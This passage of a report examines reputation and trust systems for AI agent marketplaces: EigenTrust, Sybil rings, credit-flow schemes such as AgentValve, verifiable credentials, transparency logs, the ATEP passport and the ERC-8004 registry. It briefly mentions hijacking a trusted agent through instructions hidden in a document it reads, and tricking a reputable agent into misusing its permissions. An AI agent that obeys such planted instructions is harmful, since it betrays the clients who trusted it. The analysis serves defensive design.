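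Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average can hide rare disasters. For example, an agent that does 99 jobs perfectly and publishes the hundredth client's confidential contract has an average of 0.99. Most companies would still prefer an agent that loses a few points on every job for slow delivery, though it might average only 0.95. Cairn accepts separate ratings for accuracy, speed, cost, reliability, safety and two measures of how much text an agent has to process, so a buyer can set a minimum for safety before comparing anything else.

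The case for separate scores for each type of task, like AgentReputation's cards, is less clear because each score rests on less evidence. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, compared 14 agents on tasks in seven everyday apps. Always using the best agent overall gave an average score of 0.743, and using the best agent for each app gave 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.01. Some of the gain may also be luck, because Xia and Wang used the same results to choose the best agent for each app and to score it. Separate scores should help more in a market with more specialised agents.

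When an agent has done few jobs of one type, a registry can borrow evidence from related types. It might count each translated leaflet as a tenth of a translated contract. In Xia and Wang's simulations, borrowing led to better choices when agents differed a lot, the types of task were related and evidence was scarce. But it also made cheating easy, because their formula takes a weighted average of all the agent's jobs. If an agent has translated one leaflet perfectly and no contracts, its estimated success rate for contracts is 0.1 × 1 / 0.1, or 100%. In a test on real data, an agent with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no ability to use a phone app was chosen for all the phone tasks, and a single note-taking task would have been enough to get this result.

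Xia and Wang address this by borrowing evidence from other types of job only after the agent has done at least one job of the type being scored. A cheat could get round this by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 successful note-taking tasks to win phone tasks again. The Beta model's imaginary success and failure would also help, because one successful leaflet job, counted at a tenth of the weight, would raise a newcomer's estimate for contracts only from 0.5 to 0.52.

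Xia and Wang studied tasks that a program can check, which excludes translation. For the supply agreement, the company would probably do best with separate scores for accuracy on legal texts, punctuality and confidentiality, each with its own confidence. A company that wants a product leaflet by tonight could reasonably weight the same scores differently and choose a different agent.

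## Trust passed on through other agents, and limits on fake identities

Averages and medians of ratings are reliable only while honest ratings outnumber false ones, and in an open registry one party can create as many raters as it likes. A competitor who wants to give the translation agent 1,000 bad ratings may need only 1,000 new keys. Creating many identities to gain influence over a system is called a Sybil attack. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term, John Douceur argued that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

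The purchasing agent could give weight only to raters it trusts, and to raters whom those raters trust in turn. For example, it might trust a law firm's agent that it has worked with for a year and that often buys translations. Ratings from a thousand unknown identities would then not count unless someone along the chain trusted one of them.

### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes an algorithm that turns this idea into a score, to help people on file-sharing networks avoid strangers who supplied fake files. Each agent starts with its own experience. It counts its good dealings with another agent, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the total, so that its trust in all the others adds up to 1. Without this step, a malicious agent could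 give its friends scores as high as it liked.

In an example with four agents that buy services from each other, agent C's good dealings outnumber its bad ones by eight with A and by two with D, so C places 0.8 of its trust in A and 0.2 in D.

| Trust placed by | in A | in B | in C | in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0.2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

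The algorithm also needs some pre-trusted agents, which the network's designers choose in advance. Here A is the only one. In each round, agent *j* gets a new score:

new *t*(*j*) = (1 − *a*) × [sum over all agents *i* of *c*(*i*, *j*) × *t*(*i*)] + *a* × *p*(*j*)

In this formula, *t*(*i*) is agent *i*'s current score and *c*(*i*, *j*) is the share of its trust that *i* places in *j*. The constant *a* is the fraction of all trust that goes back to the pre-trusted agents in every round, and *p*(*j*) is agent *j*'s share of that fraction. With *a* at 0.2, A receives 0.2 in every round from this part of the formula. In the second round, A's total score is 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4) + 0.2, or 0.616.

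| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.437 | 0.246 | 0.278 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.175 | 0.273 | 0.045 |
| Stable | 0.488 | 0.195 | 0.273 | 0.044 |

The scores stop changing in the third decimal place after about ten rounds. Kamvar and colleagues saw similarly fast convergence in a simulated network of 1,000 participants.

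An agent's score is the share of time a random walker would spend there. The walker usually chooses the next agent in proportion to the current agent's trust, but jumps back to A a fifth of the time. Because the scores are shares, they are relative. C ranks above B, but both could be excellent or both mediocre. An agent that nobody has tried gets the same zero as a known cheat.

### A ring of fake identities

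Now suppose D is dishonest and did a few good jobs for C only to earn C's trust. D creates fake identities, places all its trust in them, and has them place all of theirs in D.

| | A | B | C | D | All fakes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.488 | 0.195 | 0.273 | 0.044 | – |
| After the attack | 0.415 | 0.166 | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.083 |

D's own score has more than doubled, because trust that used to flow from D back to A now circulates inside the ring. One fake raises D's score as much as 1,000 do, since the fakes can only pass around the trust that C puts in. The ring keeps 80% of its trust from one round to the next, so its total trust settles at five times the amount that flows in each round. If C stops trusting D, that total falls to zero.

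The pre-trusted agent is essential here. If *a* were zero, trust would flow into the ring through C and never leave, so the ring would end up with all of it. If the returning fifth were instead split equally among all identities, the 1,000 fakes would collect nearly all of that fifth and keep it, leaving D and its fakes with more than 99% of the total.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, malicious participants made up as much as 70% of a file-sharing network. When they acted individually, about 10% of downloads were fake or faulty. Many of these came from honest participants, who supplied a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. These results assume the scores are calculated correctly. In the original design, participants calculate each other's scores and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group with over 40% of the network could falsify them. A registry that publishes its ratings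 could avoid this problem, because anyone could repeat the calculation.

### Global and personal scores

EigenTrust gives every agent one global score, so whoever chooses the pre-trusted agents influences what everyone sees. EigenKarma, a voting system that volunteers were testing in a few online communities in 2023, gives each reader a personal ranking instead. When you upvote someone's post, you place a little trust in that person, and some of that trust passes to the people they have upvoted. A post with a million fake votes stays invisible to you if nobody in your network trusts the voters.

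Personal rankings can reveal private information. Under EigenKarma's early design, somebody could open a new account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted. A competitor could use the same method to learn which suppliers a company relies on.

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer personal scores. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no reputation function can have all three of these properties:

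- It is symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of trust links. If the agents swap names, their scores move with the names.
- It is nontrivial, meaning that it doesn't just give everyone the same score.
- It is rank-Sybil-proof, meaning that an attacker can never use fake identities to draw level with or overtake an agent that ranked above it.

The attacker in this theorem can create any number of identities and any links from them, but it can't make honest agents trust it more.

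To prove this, suppose an attacker ranks below some agent U. The attacker creates a fake copy of every other agent and reproduces all the links among them, with itself joining the two halves. The real and fake halves have the same structure, so a symmetric function must give U and its copy the same score. One of the attacker's identities therefore ranks as high as U. Loiseau (2016) adds in *Incentives in online systems II* that the theorem holds even if the attacker may create only one extra identity.

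A function that starts from a particular evaluator isn't symmetric in this sense. The purchasing agent is in the real half, and its trust can reach the fake half only through the attacker, so the two halves are no longer interchangeable. EigenTrust with named pre-trusted agents isn't symmetric either. But a function that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unsafe, as the example of D's ring showed. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe a similar attack, with a single fake identity, on a personalised version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

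### Maximum flow

Some systems treat trust as a limited amount of credit. Each link from one agent to another can carry only so much, and an agent's score is the most credit that can flow to it from the evaluator along all paths combined.

Suppose the law firm's agent extends $6 of credit to an attacker, a proofreading agent extends $4, and no other honest agent extends any. The attacker creates 1,000 identities and has them extend $1,000 of credit to each other. Credit from honest agents can still reach these identities only through the two original links, which total $10, so no identity can score more than 10.

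However, plain maximum flow limits each identity separately. All 1,000 could score 10, and if 1,000 buyers each trusted a different one with $10, the attacker could steal $10,000. Stannat and colleagues therefore consider maximum flow vulnerable, because the total is what matters to an attacker. To keep the total at $10, the system has to reserve credit while somebody is using it. Once one buyer's $10 payment has used up the credit on both links, none is left for the other 999 identities.

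Maximum flow also lets an attacker improve its rank by lowering others' scores. Say a buyer extends $10 to the attacker and $4 to a rival, and the attacker extends $8 to the same rival. The rival scores 12 and the attacker 10. If the attacker withdraws its $8, the rival drops to 4, below the attacker. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as protecting scores but not ranks. Stannat and colleagues say it protects both, but their reason concerns only the attacker's own scores. According to Loiseau, ranking agents by the shortest chain of trust leading to them protects both. But this method ignores most of the evidence, so a single hasty endorsement from a close contact could outweigh a hundred careful ones from further away.

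### AgentValve

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, apply the flow method to payments between AI agents, with the credit set aside as it should be. Their October prototype runs on an Ethereum-style blockchain. Say the purchasing agent extends $800 of credit to the law firm's agent, which extends $600 to the translation agent. The $500 payment would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent asks a pathfinder, a program that anyone can run, for a route to the translation agent. A route can combine several chains of trust, up to a fixed number and length.
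2. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, checks that every link has enough free credit.
3. If so, the contract pays the translation agent $500 and reserves $500 on both links. They now have $300 and $100 free.
4. If the purchasing agent reports that the job went well, the contract frees the reserved credit and adds a direct link worth $500 from the purchasing agent to the translation agent.
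5. If it reports that the job went badly, the reserved $500 disappears from both links for good. A neutral report frees the credit without adding any, and so does silence until the deadline.

A complaint doesn't recover the money, but it reduces both the company's credit to the law firm's agent and the law firm's credit to the translator. An agent that vouches for bad sellers therefore loses some of its own standing.

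The network's designers start it by choosing some honest agents, called TrustRoots, which have a limited amount of credit to give out. A new seller can get credit from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee of the same amount. The seller therefore pays $100 in total for $100 of starting credit, whether it uses one identity or fifty.

Zhang and colleagues prove two main limits on the damage. First, honest agents can lose at most the total credit they extend to dishonest ones at any moment, however many identities the dishonest agents have. Second, there is a limit on how much credit between honest agents a malicious buyer can destroy with false complaints. The buyer must first earn credit by paying honest sellers, and if chains can have at most six links, every $100 it pays them lets it destroy at most $500 of credit.

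The researchers tested the first limit by adding up to 10,000 fake identities to a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The amount at risk stayed the same. Under two simpler policies, which set spending limits by the number or value of good reviews, that amount grew 10,000-fold. The comparison is less impressive because the researchers had defined the simpler policies so that every fake identity added the same amount. In a deliberately constructed worst case, false complaints destroyed 15 times what the attacker had paid, exactly the maximum for chains of 16 links. On the Ethereum network, the average never exceeded 3.6 times.

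The system would also refuse many honest payments, which is a bigger problem for users. The researchers tried 100 payments on the Ethereum network, none larger than about $12. For 44 of them, the network didn't have enough credit on any combination of routes. Fifty went through when each payment could use up to eight chains of up to ten links, but only 13 did when it was limited to one chain of at most two links. A $500 payment for a translation would probably fail on today's network. A larger and denser market might solve the problem, since all 100 payments succeeded under the eight-chain, ten-link limits on an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each.

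Approving a payment over a single link costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in fees, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. A chain of eight links costs roughly $0.11 to $0.56. Most payments might need only one link, since 87% of the transfers in the data repeated an earlier one between the same two owners.

The limit on losses applies only at a single moment, but losses can add up over time. If the lawyer finds the mistranslated clause after the deadline for feedback, the contract has already restored the credit, and the translation agent can use it to cheat the next buyer. A seller with $500 of credit that does this once a month takes $6,000 in a year. Credit also grows with every satisfied customer, so five good jobs at $500 each add $2,500 the seller can later exploit. Zhang and colleagues suggest different deadlines for different services, but a longer deadline ties up credit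 for longer. A malicious buyer can already block others by reserving credit, letting the deadline pass and reserving it again.

### Where passed-on trust fails

An agent that does good work may still be a poor judge of other agents. Kamvar and colleagues assume that participants who supply honest files will probably also rate others honestly. That is plausible for file sharing, where both depend on honesty, but an excellent translation agent may not know which booking agents are reliable. Attackers can also exploit the assumption. Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack in which one group supplies only good files and uses the reputation it earns to promote a second group that supplies only fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust does poorly against a particular attack in which two kinds of malicious participant work together. A registry could keep separate scores for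 an agent's work and for its ratings of others.

Newcomers have no links, so no trust reaches them. EigenTrust selects a participant with a score of zero 10% of the time, which gives honest newcomers a start but also gives cheats a steady supply of victims. AgentValve lets a newcomer pay a fee to become eligible for jobs, but a translation agent whose smallest job costs $500 would have to pay $500 to be eligible for its first one.

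Well-connected agents gain power over the others. If the law firm's agent is the only link between the company and most translators, it can charge for its recommendations or cut off a translator it dislikes. Popular agents also become more popular. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 20 honest participants in which everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring participant available. One participant came to dominate the network, but it was a different one in each run, so its position was at least partly luck. Choosing whom to download from at random, with probability proportional to the scores, largely prevented this.

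An attacker can also take over an agent that others already trust, by stealing its key or by hiding instructions in a document it reads. In the four-agent example, suppose D hijacks C and redirects all of C's trust to itself. Even if no other agent changes its ratings, D's score rises from 0.103 to 0.296, the highest of all, and D and its fakes together hold 53% of the trust in the network.

The protection from maximum flow also depends on honest agents staying honest. The attacker with 1,000 identities could draw only $10, of which $6 came through the law firm's agent. If other honest agents have extended $5,000 of credit to the law firm's agent and the attacker hijacks it, the limit becomes $5,004. A cap on how much credit any one agent can receive would reduce the damage, but the network would then refuse honest payments even more often.

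## Making the record portable and open to audit

Suppose the translation agent wants to use its good record on one marketplace to win customers on another. The second marketplace needs the data, say 388 successes in 400 jobs, and proof that they are genuine, because anybody can type those numbers. It also needs to know what the numbers mean, for example whether a job that the client cancelled counted as a failure. Digital signatures provide the proof fairly easily. Conveying what the numbers mean is harder, since two marketplaces can both sign "97% successful" after counting different things.

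### A credential from issue to revocation

A verifiable credential is a signed statement about a subject that anyone can check against the issuer's public key. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, set out the standard format, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in May 2025. They have in mind things like driving licences and university degrees, but the format also suits a satisfied client of the translation agent:

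1. The client, as issuer, writes that the agent translated a Korean contract on time and that a lawyer found no errors in ten clauses. It signs the statement and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent, as holder, stores the credential.
3. When another buyer asks for evidence, the agent sends a presentation, which contains one or more credentials or selected facts from them. The agent can sign the presentation with its own key to show that it didn't copy somebody else's credential.
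4. The buyer, as verifier, looks up the client's public key, checks the signature and checks that the credential is still valid.
5. The buyer decides whether to rely on it. Sporny and colleagues stress that a credential can pass verification and still be false. The client might be the operator's brother.

The client may later discover a mistake and want to withdraw its praise. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes a way to do this. Each credential gives the address of a status list and a position in it, such as 94,567. The list is a long string of zeros and ones. To cancel the credential, the issuer changes the digit at that position from 0 to 1. The issuer can reverse a suspension but not a revocation.

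Buyers check whether a credential has been revoked by downloading the client's whole status list, because a separate page for each credential would let the client see each time somebody was considering the translation agent. The list must have at least 131,072 positions. At that length it takes up only 16 kilobytes, and it compresses to a few hundred bytes if there are few revocations. The length gives little privacy if the client has issued only three credentials, because anyone who downloads the list is probably interested in one of those three. A marketplace could run one list for many clients, or the agent could send the buyer a recent signed copy.

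### Leaving out the bad ones

The company with the $500 supply agreement signs a credential recording that two of ten clauses were wrong and sends it to the translation agent, which deletes it. Revocation can't help, because every credential the agent shows is genuine. An agent with 70 good jobs and 30 bad ones can present only the 70 good credentials, and the Beta model would give it a score of 0.99 instead of 0.70.

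Cryptographers were discussing this problem in the 1990s. *Negative credentials* (Finney, 1996) describes a method by David Chaum for proving that you haven't cheated on any of your contracts without revealing anything else about yourself. Nakamoto Institute's *Negative Reputations* proposes that buyers demand "non-negative credentials", in which somebody who has recorded many of a party's transactions states that it never did certain bad things. But the translation agent could choose whom to ask. If it cheats on one marketplace and behaves well on another, the second can truthfully report no cheating.

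It is safer to keep the record with a third party, such as a marketplace, blockchain registry or transparency log, where buyers can look it up under the agent's identifier. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) specify a general design for transparency logs in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. They wrote it for statements about software, such as security scans, but the log works the same way whatever the statements are about.

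The purchasing agent would register the order as soon as the translation agent accepted it, and the evaluation after the lawyer's review. The design lets one party submit a statement that another has signed, so the purchasing agent could register the translation agent's signed acceptance. The next buyer would see the bad evaluation even if the translation agent didn't want to show it. An order with no evaluation would also be visible, and a buyer could ask what happened.

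Issuers can still register some of their statements and withhold others, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. The translation agent could offer a discount to clients who keep their jobs off the log. Buyers can limit what the agent gains from this by ignoring praise without proof of registration in a log they trust, as Birkholz and colleagues recommend. The agent would then earn no reputation from its unlogged jobs, but it could still hide the bad ones.

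### Merkle trees and their two proofs

The log's operator might also be dishonest and delete bad evaluations for a fee. A data structure called a Merkle tree makes such deletions detectable. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines one for public logs of website certificates, which domain owners can monitor for certificates they never requested. An agent's operator could monitor a log of evaluations in the same way.

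For a log with eight evaluations, the log's software computes a hash of each one. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes, then one, called the root. The log's operator signs the root. Changing a single letter in any evaluation changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. To check evaluation 3, a buyer needs three hashes from the log:

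| Step | The buyer already has | The log supplies | Hashing them together gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of evaluation 3 | Hash of evaluation 4 | Hash for 3–4 |
| 2 | Hash for 3–4 | Hash for 1–2 | Hash for 1–4 |
| 3 | Hash for 1–4 | Hash for 5–8 | The root |

If the result matches the signed root, evaluation 3 is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

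A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose the buyer saved the root when the log had six evaluations, and the log now has eight. The log supplies the hashes for 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The buyer combines the hashes for 1–4 and 5–6, which should give the old root. The buyer then combines the hashes for 5–6 and 7–8, and combines the result with the hash for 1–4, which should give the new root. If somebody had altered or removed one of the first six evaluations, no three hashes could produce both roots unless the hash function had been broken. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

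A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees, showing the company one that contains its complaint and everyone else one that doesn't. Each tree would pass both tests on its own. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Users can detect the second tree by comparing the roots they have received, but somebody has to organise the comparison.

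Like receipts, valid proofs don't show that the record is complete. To be sure of seeing every entry about the translation agent, a buyer has to download the whole log or rely on a monitor that has done so. At half a kilobyte per entry, about the size of one of Figuera's receipts, a million entries take up roughly half a gigabyte. That is manageable for a monitor but too much for a buyer to download for one $500 job.

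As Birkholz and colleagues point out, registering a statement in a log proves only that the issuer made it, not that it was true. A competitor's false complaint therefore gets the same kind of proof as an honest one. But the competitor can't later deny having signed the complaint, and anyone can look up what else the competitor has signed.

### ATEP, a passport for agents

The Agent Trust and Execution Passport (ATEP) is a format for moving records between marketplaces. Stone (2026) proposes it in *ATEP* on behalf of SwarmSync.AI, a marketplace for agents. The September version is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It has no official standing and expires on 8 March 2027 unless Stone renews it.

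A passport lists the marketplace that issued it, the number of sessions (separate pieces of work), how many succeeded and failed, the agent's costs, the websites and types of action involved, a trust tier, and badges for particular achievements. The main score is the success rate, which is the number of successful sessions divided by the total number of sessions. In Stone's example, an agent with 119 successes in 127 sessions scores 0.937.

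The trust tier determines what the agent may do in a web browser and how much of a client's payment a third party holds back until the job is done. The default rules are:

| Tier | Minimum sessions | Also required | New permission | Share of payment held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 0 | – | Read pages | All |
| Basic | 10 | – | Click and type | All |
| Verified | 50 | A cryptographic key | Log in | For example 80% |
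| Trusted | 200 | Manual review by the marketplace | Pay | For example 50% |

Automatic promotions don't depend on the success rate. An agent that failed all of its first 50 sessions would still become Verified once it had a key, and clients would then get less protection. Tiers also never fall automatically. Stone says this prevents operators from manipulating their tier by deleting selected sessions, but the logs aren't supposed to allow deletion. Some badges do depend on the success rate, but the rate covers the agent's whole history. If an operator switched to a worse model after 1,000 successes and the next 100 sessions all failed, the agent would still have a 90.9% rate and qualify for the 90% badge.

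Stone claims that nobody can inflate the statistics, because marketplaces calculate them from append-only logs. Such logs stop an operator from deleting failures, but the operator can still hire its own agent for 200 trivial jobs, and a marketplace that wants to attract business could add invented sessions to the log. An outsider who receives a passport can't check for either, because the logs are internal.

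Stone's March version signed passports with a code that a buyer could check only with the marketplace's secret key, and anyone with that key could also forge passports. The September version uses an ordinary public-key signature. However, only the full passport has a signature field, and the marketplace gives it only to authorised users, such as the agent's owner. A stranger can read the public version on the marketplace's site but can't verify a copy from anywhere else.

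Stone requires a marketplace that invents a badge to put its own web domain in the badge's name, so that two marketplaces can't use one name for different achievements. It has no equivalent rule for the word "successful". When a third party holds the payment, a session counts as successful if the seller gets the money. If a client pays for a translation and finds errors a month later, the session is still recorded as a success for the agent.

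Combining passports makes this worse. ATEP weights each marketplace's success rate by its number of sessions, so an agent with a 60% success rate over 50 real jobs and a perfect rate over 950 easy ones elsewhere would have a combined rate of 98%. Stone recommends that marketplaces treat imported figures as advisory and suggests a probation period of perhaps five local sessions, but five jobs would rarely be enough to distinguish an agent with a 90% success rate from one with a 98% rate.

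### Credentials that set an agent's authority

Tomašev and colleagues prefer a portfolio of signed credentials for specific tasks to a single score. They note that an agent can inflate a general record by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. Like AgentReputation's cards, separate credentials limit this inflation. The purchasing agent could also search for an agent with a legal translation credential from a body the purchasing agent respects.

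The portfolio also influences how much freedom the agent gets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest spending caps and compulsory supervision for agents with little trust, and few interventions for those with a strong reputation. For example, the company might apply these rules:

| Evidence the agent presents | What the company allows |
|---|---|
| None | Public leaflets up to $50; a person reads every page |
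| 50 leaflets, checked by clients | Leaflets without review; contracts only with full legal review |
| 30 contracts, checked by lawyers | Contracts up to $500; a lawyer reads ten clauses |

A good record shouldn't be enough for sensitive work. Tomašev and colleagues would give access only for the duration of the task and sometimes require a person's approval, since an attacker can trick a reputable agent into misusing its permissions. They would also cancel an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation dropped suddenly. That could stop a hijacked agent quickly, but it would give competitors a reason to submit a burst of false complaints while the agent was working.

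This proposal includes no experiments and doesn't fully deal with missing credentials. A client issues a credential after verifying that the agent completed the task, so a failed job may leave the portfolio unchanged. Tomašev and colleagues separately describe a ledger that records failures as well as successes. A buyer would need both the credentials for details and the ledger to see how many jobs went badly.

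### Recomputing a score

Even with an honest log, a registry could calculate its scores wrongly or favour agents that pay it. Anyone who wants to check a score independently needs quite a lot of information:

| What the auditor needs | Why |
|---|---|
| Every rating, including any that the registry excluded, with the reason | The registry may have dropped inconvenient ones |
| The log's signed root and its full list of entries | The ratings supplied may be incomplete |
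| The raters' public keys and the dates when they were valid | Some ratings may be forgeries |
| The formula, all its constants and the date of every change | A different half-life gives a different score |
| The weight of each rater, and any agents trusted from the start | EigenTrust's results depend on them |
| The exact time of the calculation | In Cairn, ten perfect ratings give 0.821 at once but 0.723 three days later |
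| The corrections in force at that time | The score may have included a rating that its author had withdrawn |

Birkholz and colleagues similarly require a log's operator to give auditors enough information to repeat the checks it made before admitting each statement, and to register its own rules as entries in the log. An auditor can then see which rules applied on a given day. A registry could record its scoring formula in the same way, and Cairn's event log already lets others replay its scores.

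By this standard, ATEP is only partly auditable. Anyone can divide 119 by 127, but only the marketplace can check whether there were 119 successes. Even a complete audit wouldn't test whether the ratings were accurate. If a lawyer missed an error, the auditor would reproduce a score that was too high.

### Keeping clients and tasks confidential

Openness to audit conflicts with the company's wish to keep its supply agreement private. Logging only a hash of the document hides its text, but the time and type of a job can still reveal sensitive information. If the log shows that a client ordered eight urgent Korean legal translations in a week, the client's competitors may guess that it is negotiating a deal. ATEP's public passport lists the websites an agent has used most, up to a maximum of 50. If the agent works inside its clients' systems, this list could reveal who those clients are.

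Selective disclosure lets a holder reveal some facts in a credential and hide the rest. AnonCreds, a specification for private credentials, lets a holder prove that a number meets a condition without revealing the number. The translation agent could show that a client paid at least $400 for a job without giving the client's name or the exact price. The holder can also prove that nobody has revoked the credential, without giving an identifier that would let two buyers link their records. Some of these methods are not yet official standards. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0*, one based on BBS signatures had to wait for the IETF to finalise the signature technique.

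ATEP's signature doesn't work this way. It covers the whole passport, so an agent that removed the cost figures would invalidate it.

However, the more an agent can hide, the more easily it can hide failures. A sensible compromise would let agents conceal details within an entry, such as the client's name, but keep the number of entries and their outcomes public. Small clients might still be recognisable. If only one company in a region buys Korean legal translations, removing its name doesn't protect it much.

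### Correcting the record and replying to it

Credit reports pose a similar problem. Private agencies compile them, lenders use them to judge strangers, and mistakes are common. In a study of 1,001 consumers that the US Federal Trade Commission released in 2013, about a fifth had an error that an agency corrected after a dispute. About 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for credit.

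The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, with its later amendments, gives consumers several rights that a registry of agents could adapt:

| Credit-reporting rule | A version for agents |
|---|---|
| The agency generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must notify whoever supplied the entry | An arbitrator asks the rater for the receipt, the files and the reasons |
| It must correct or delete what is wrong or what it can't verify | The arbitrator cancels the evaluation, and scores no longer include it |
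| If the dispute remains unresolved, the consumer can add a short statement, and later reports must include it or a summary | The operator can attach a signed reply that buyers see next to the evaluation |
| Most negative information must disappear from reports after seven years | Old evaluations stop counting after a fixed period |

Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, so a correction has to be a new entry. Birkholz and colleagues' design lets an issuer replace an earlier statement by registering another about the same subject, but the old statement stays in the log. If the log holds only a hash, whoever stores the text of a false accusation can still delete that text. Stone acknowledges that a marketplace can't force others to delete copies of passports they already hold, and recommends publishing a status so that buyers know to reject withdrawn passports.

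A hostile rater won't correct its own false complaint, so someone else needs the power to cancel it. Longley and colleagues allow this by letting a party other than the credential's issuer control the status list. Raters would have to agree to this arbitrator when they issue their evaluations.

While a dispute is open, the evaluation should probably still count, with a note that the operator contests it. If disputes automatically suspended evaluations, a dishonest operator could keep a clean record for 30 days at a time by disputing every complaint. US credit agencies can dismiss frivolous disputes, and a registry could also require a small deposit that operators lose if a dispute is baseless.

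Credit law relies mainly on consumers to challenge entries about themselves. That wouldn't work for false praise, which the agent's operator has no reason to dispute. A registry should therefore let buyers and competitors challenge good evaluations too.

Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering an agent's reputation retroactively when errors come to light months later, even if the deadline for financial claims has passed. Under ATEP, a session's status can only move forward, from running to completed or failed, so a marketplace couldn't reclassify the translation as a failure after the lawyer found the errors. It also couldn't clear an agent whose job it had wrongly marked as failed.

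Replies can also conflict with confidentiality. The translation agent's operator may believe clause 7 was ambiguous in the Korean original but can't explain this publicly without quoting the company's contract. The arbitrator would have to read both documents in private and publish only the decision. Buyers couldn't check the evidence themselves, so they would have to trust the arbitrator.

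## What happened when an open registry was used: ERC-8004 in 2026

ERC-8004 gives AI agents a record that outsiders can audit, unlike a marketplace's private logs. The ratings are on a blockchain, where anyone can read them and nobody can delete them, and an outsider can repeat the scoring calculation exactly. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BSC (BNB Smart Chain) and Base, two cheaper blockchains that can run the same programs. By 13 May the three chains held about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings, but a buyer could have learned very little from most of the ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, which Xihan Xiong of Imperial College London and five colleagues released in June and revised in October, examined all of these agents and ratings.

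### Three registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries in a first draft in August 2025. Each is a program on the blockchain, and each leaves a good deal to outside services:

| Registry | What it stores | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent, its owner, its payment address and a link to a registration file | Finding out whether the agent works as described |
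| Reputation | Clients' ratings, each with a number, up to two tags saying what it measures, and a mark if the rater has withdrawn it | Interpreting the numbers, checking that jobs took place, and detecting fake raters |
| Validation | Requests for an independent check of an agent's work, and the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 | Doing the check, paying for it, and penalising wrong answers |

The reputation part changed a lot before launch. In the first draft, the blockchain recorded only that an agent had given a client permission to rate it, and the client published the rating in its own file. The agent could not withdraw this permission because, according to a reply on the designers' behalf in the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, agents would otherwise have done so after every bad rating. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the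 rated agent's signed permission. Critics in the thread wanted to drop both the compulsory score and the permission step, which they said would discourage feedback without stopping fake raters. The version that launched has no permission step and accepts almost any number as a rating.

The permission step would have forced a competitor to hire an agent before attacking its record, although, as the critics pointed out, an operator could still have given permission to its own fake clients. A scale from 0 to 100 would have kept any one rating from outweighing thousands of others.

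### One agent from registration to feedback

The translation agent's operator could use the launched version like this:

1. The operator registers the agent and receives a token with a number, say 22. The token is an NFT, so the operator can sell it.
2. The operator links the token to a registration file, which gives the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services, such as its A2A Agent Card.
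3. A purchasing agent finds the file and asks the Reputation Registry for a summary. It has to list the raters whose opinions it wants to count, and it can ask for a single tag. The registry returns the mean.
4. The purchasing agent pays for the job. It might use x402, a web payment protocol in which the buyer signs a transfer of USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and a third party submits it.
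5. After the lawyer's review, the purchasing agent submits a rating of 80, tagged "accuracy" and "legal". It can add a link to a file that names the task and the payment.
6. If the purchasing agent later withdraws the rating, the registry marks it as withdrawn but keeps it visible. Anyone can attach a reply, including the operator.

The registry's only check on the rater in step 5 is that the address doesn't belong to the agent's owner or to somebody the owner has authorised to manage the agent. An operator can get around this by using a new address. The rater needs no deposit, no registration and no earlier dealings with the agent.

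The ratings are attached to the token's number, so they go with the token when the operator sells it. The new owner gets the agent's good record but not necessarily the software that was rated. Sales are public, so a customer could at least check whether the token had recently been sold.

### Who registered

Most of the registrations were not working agents.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
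| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
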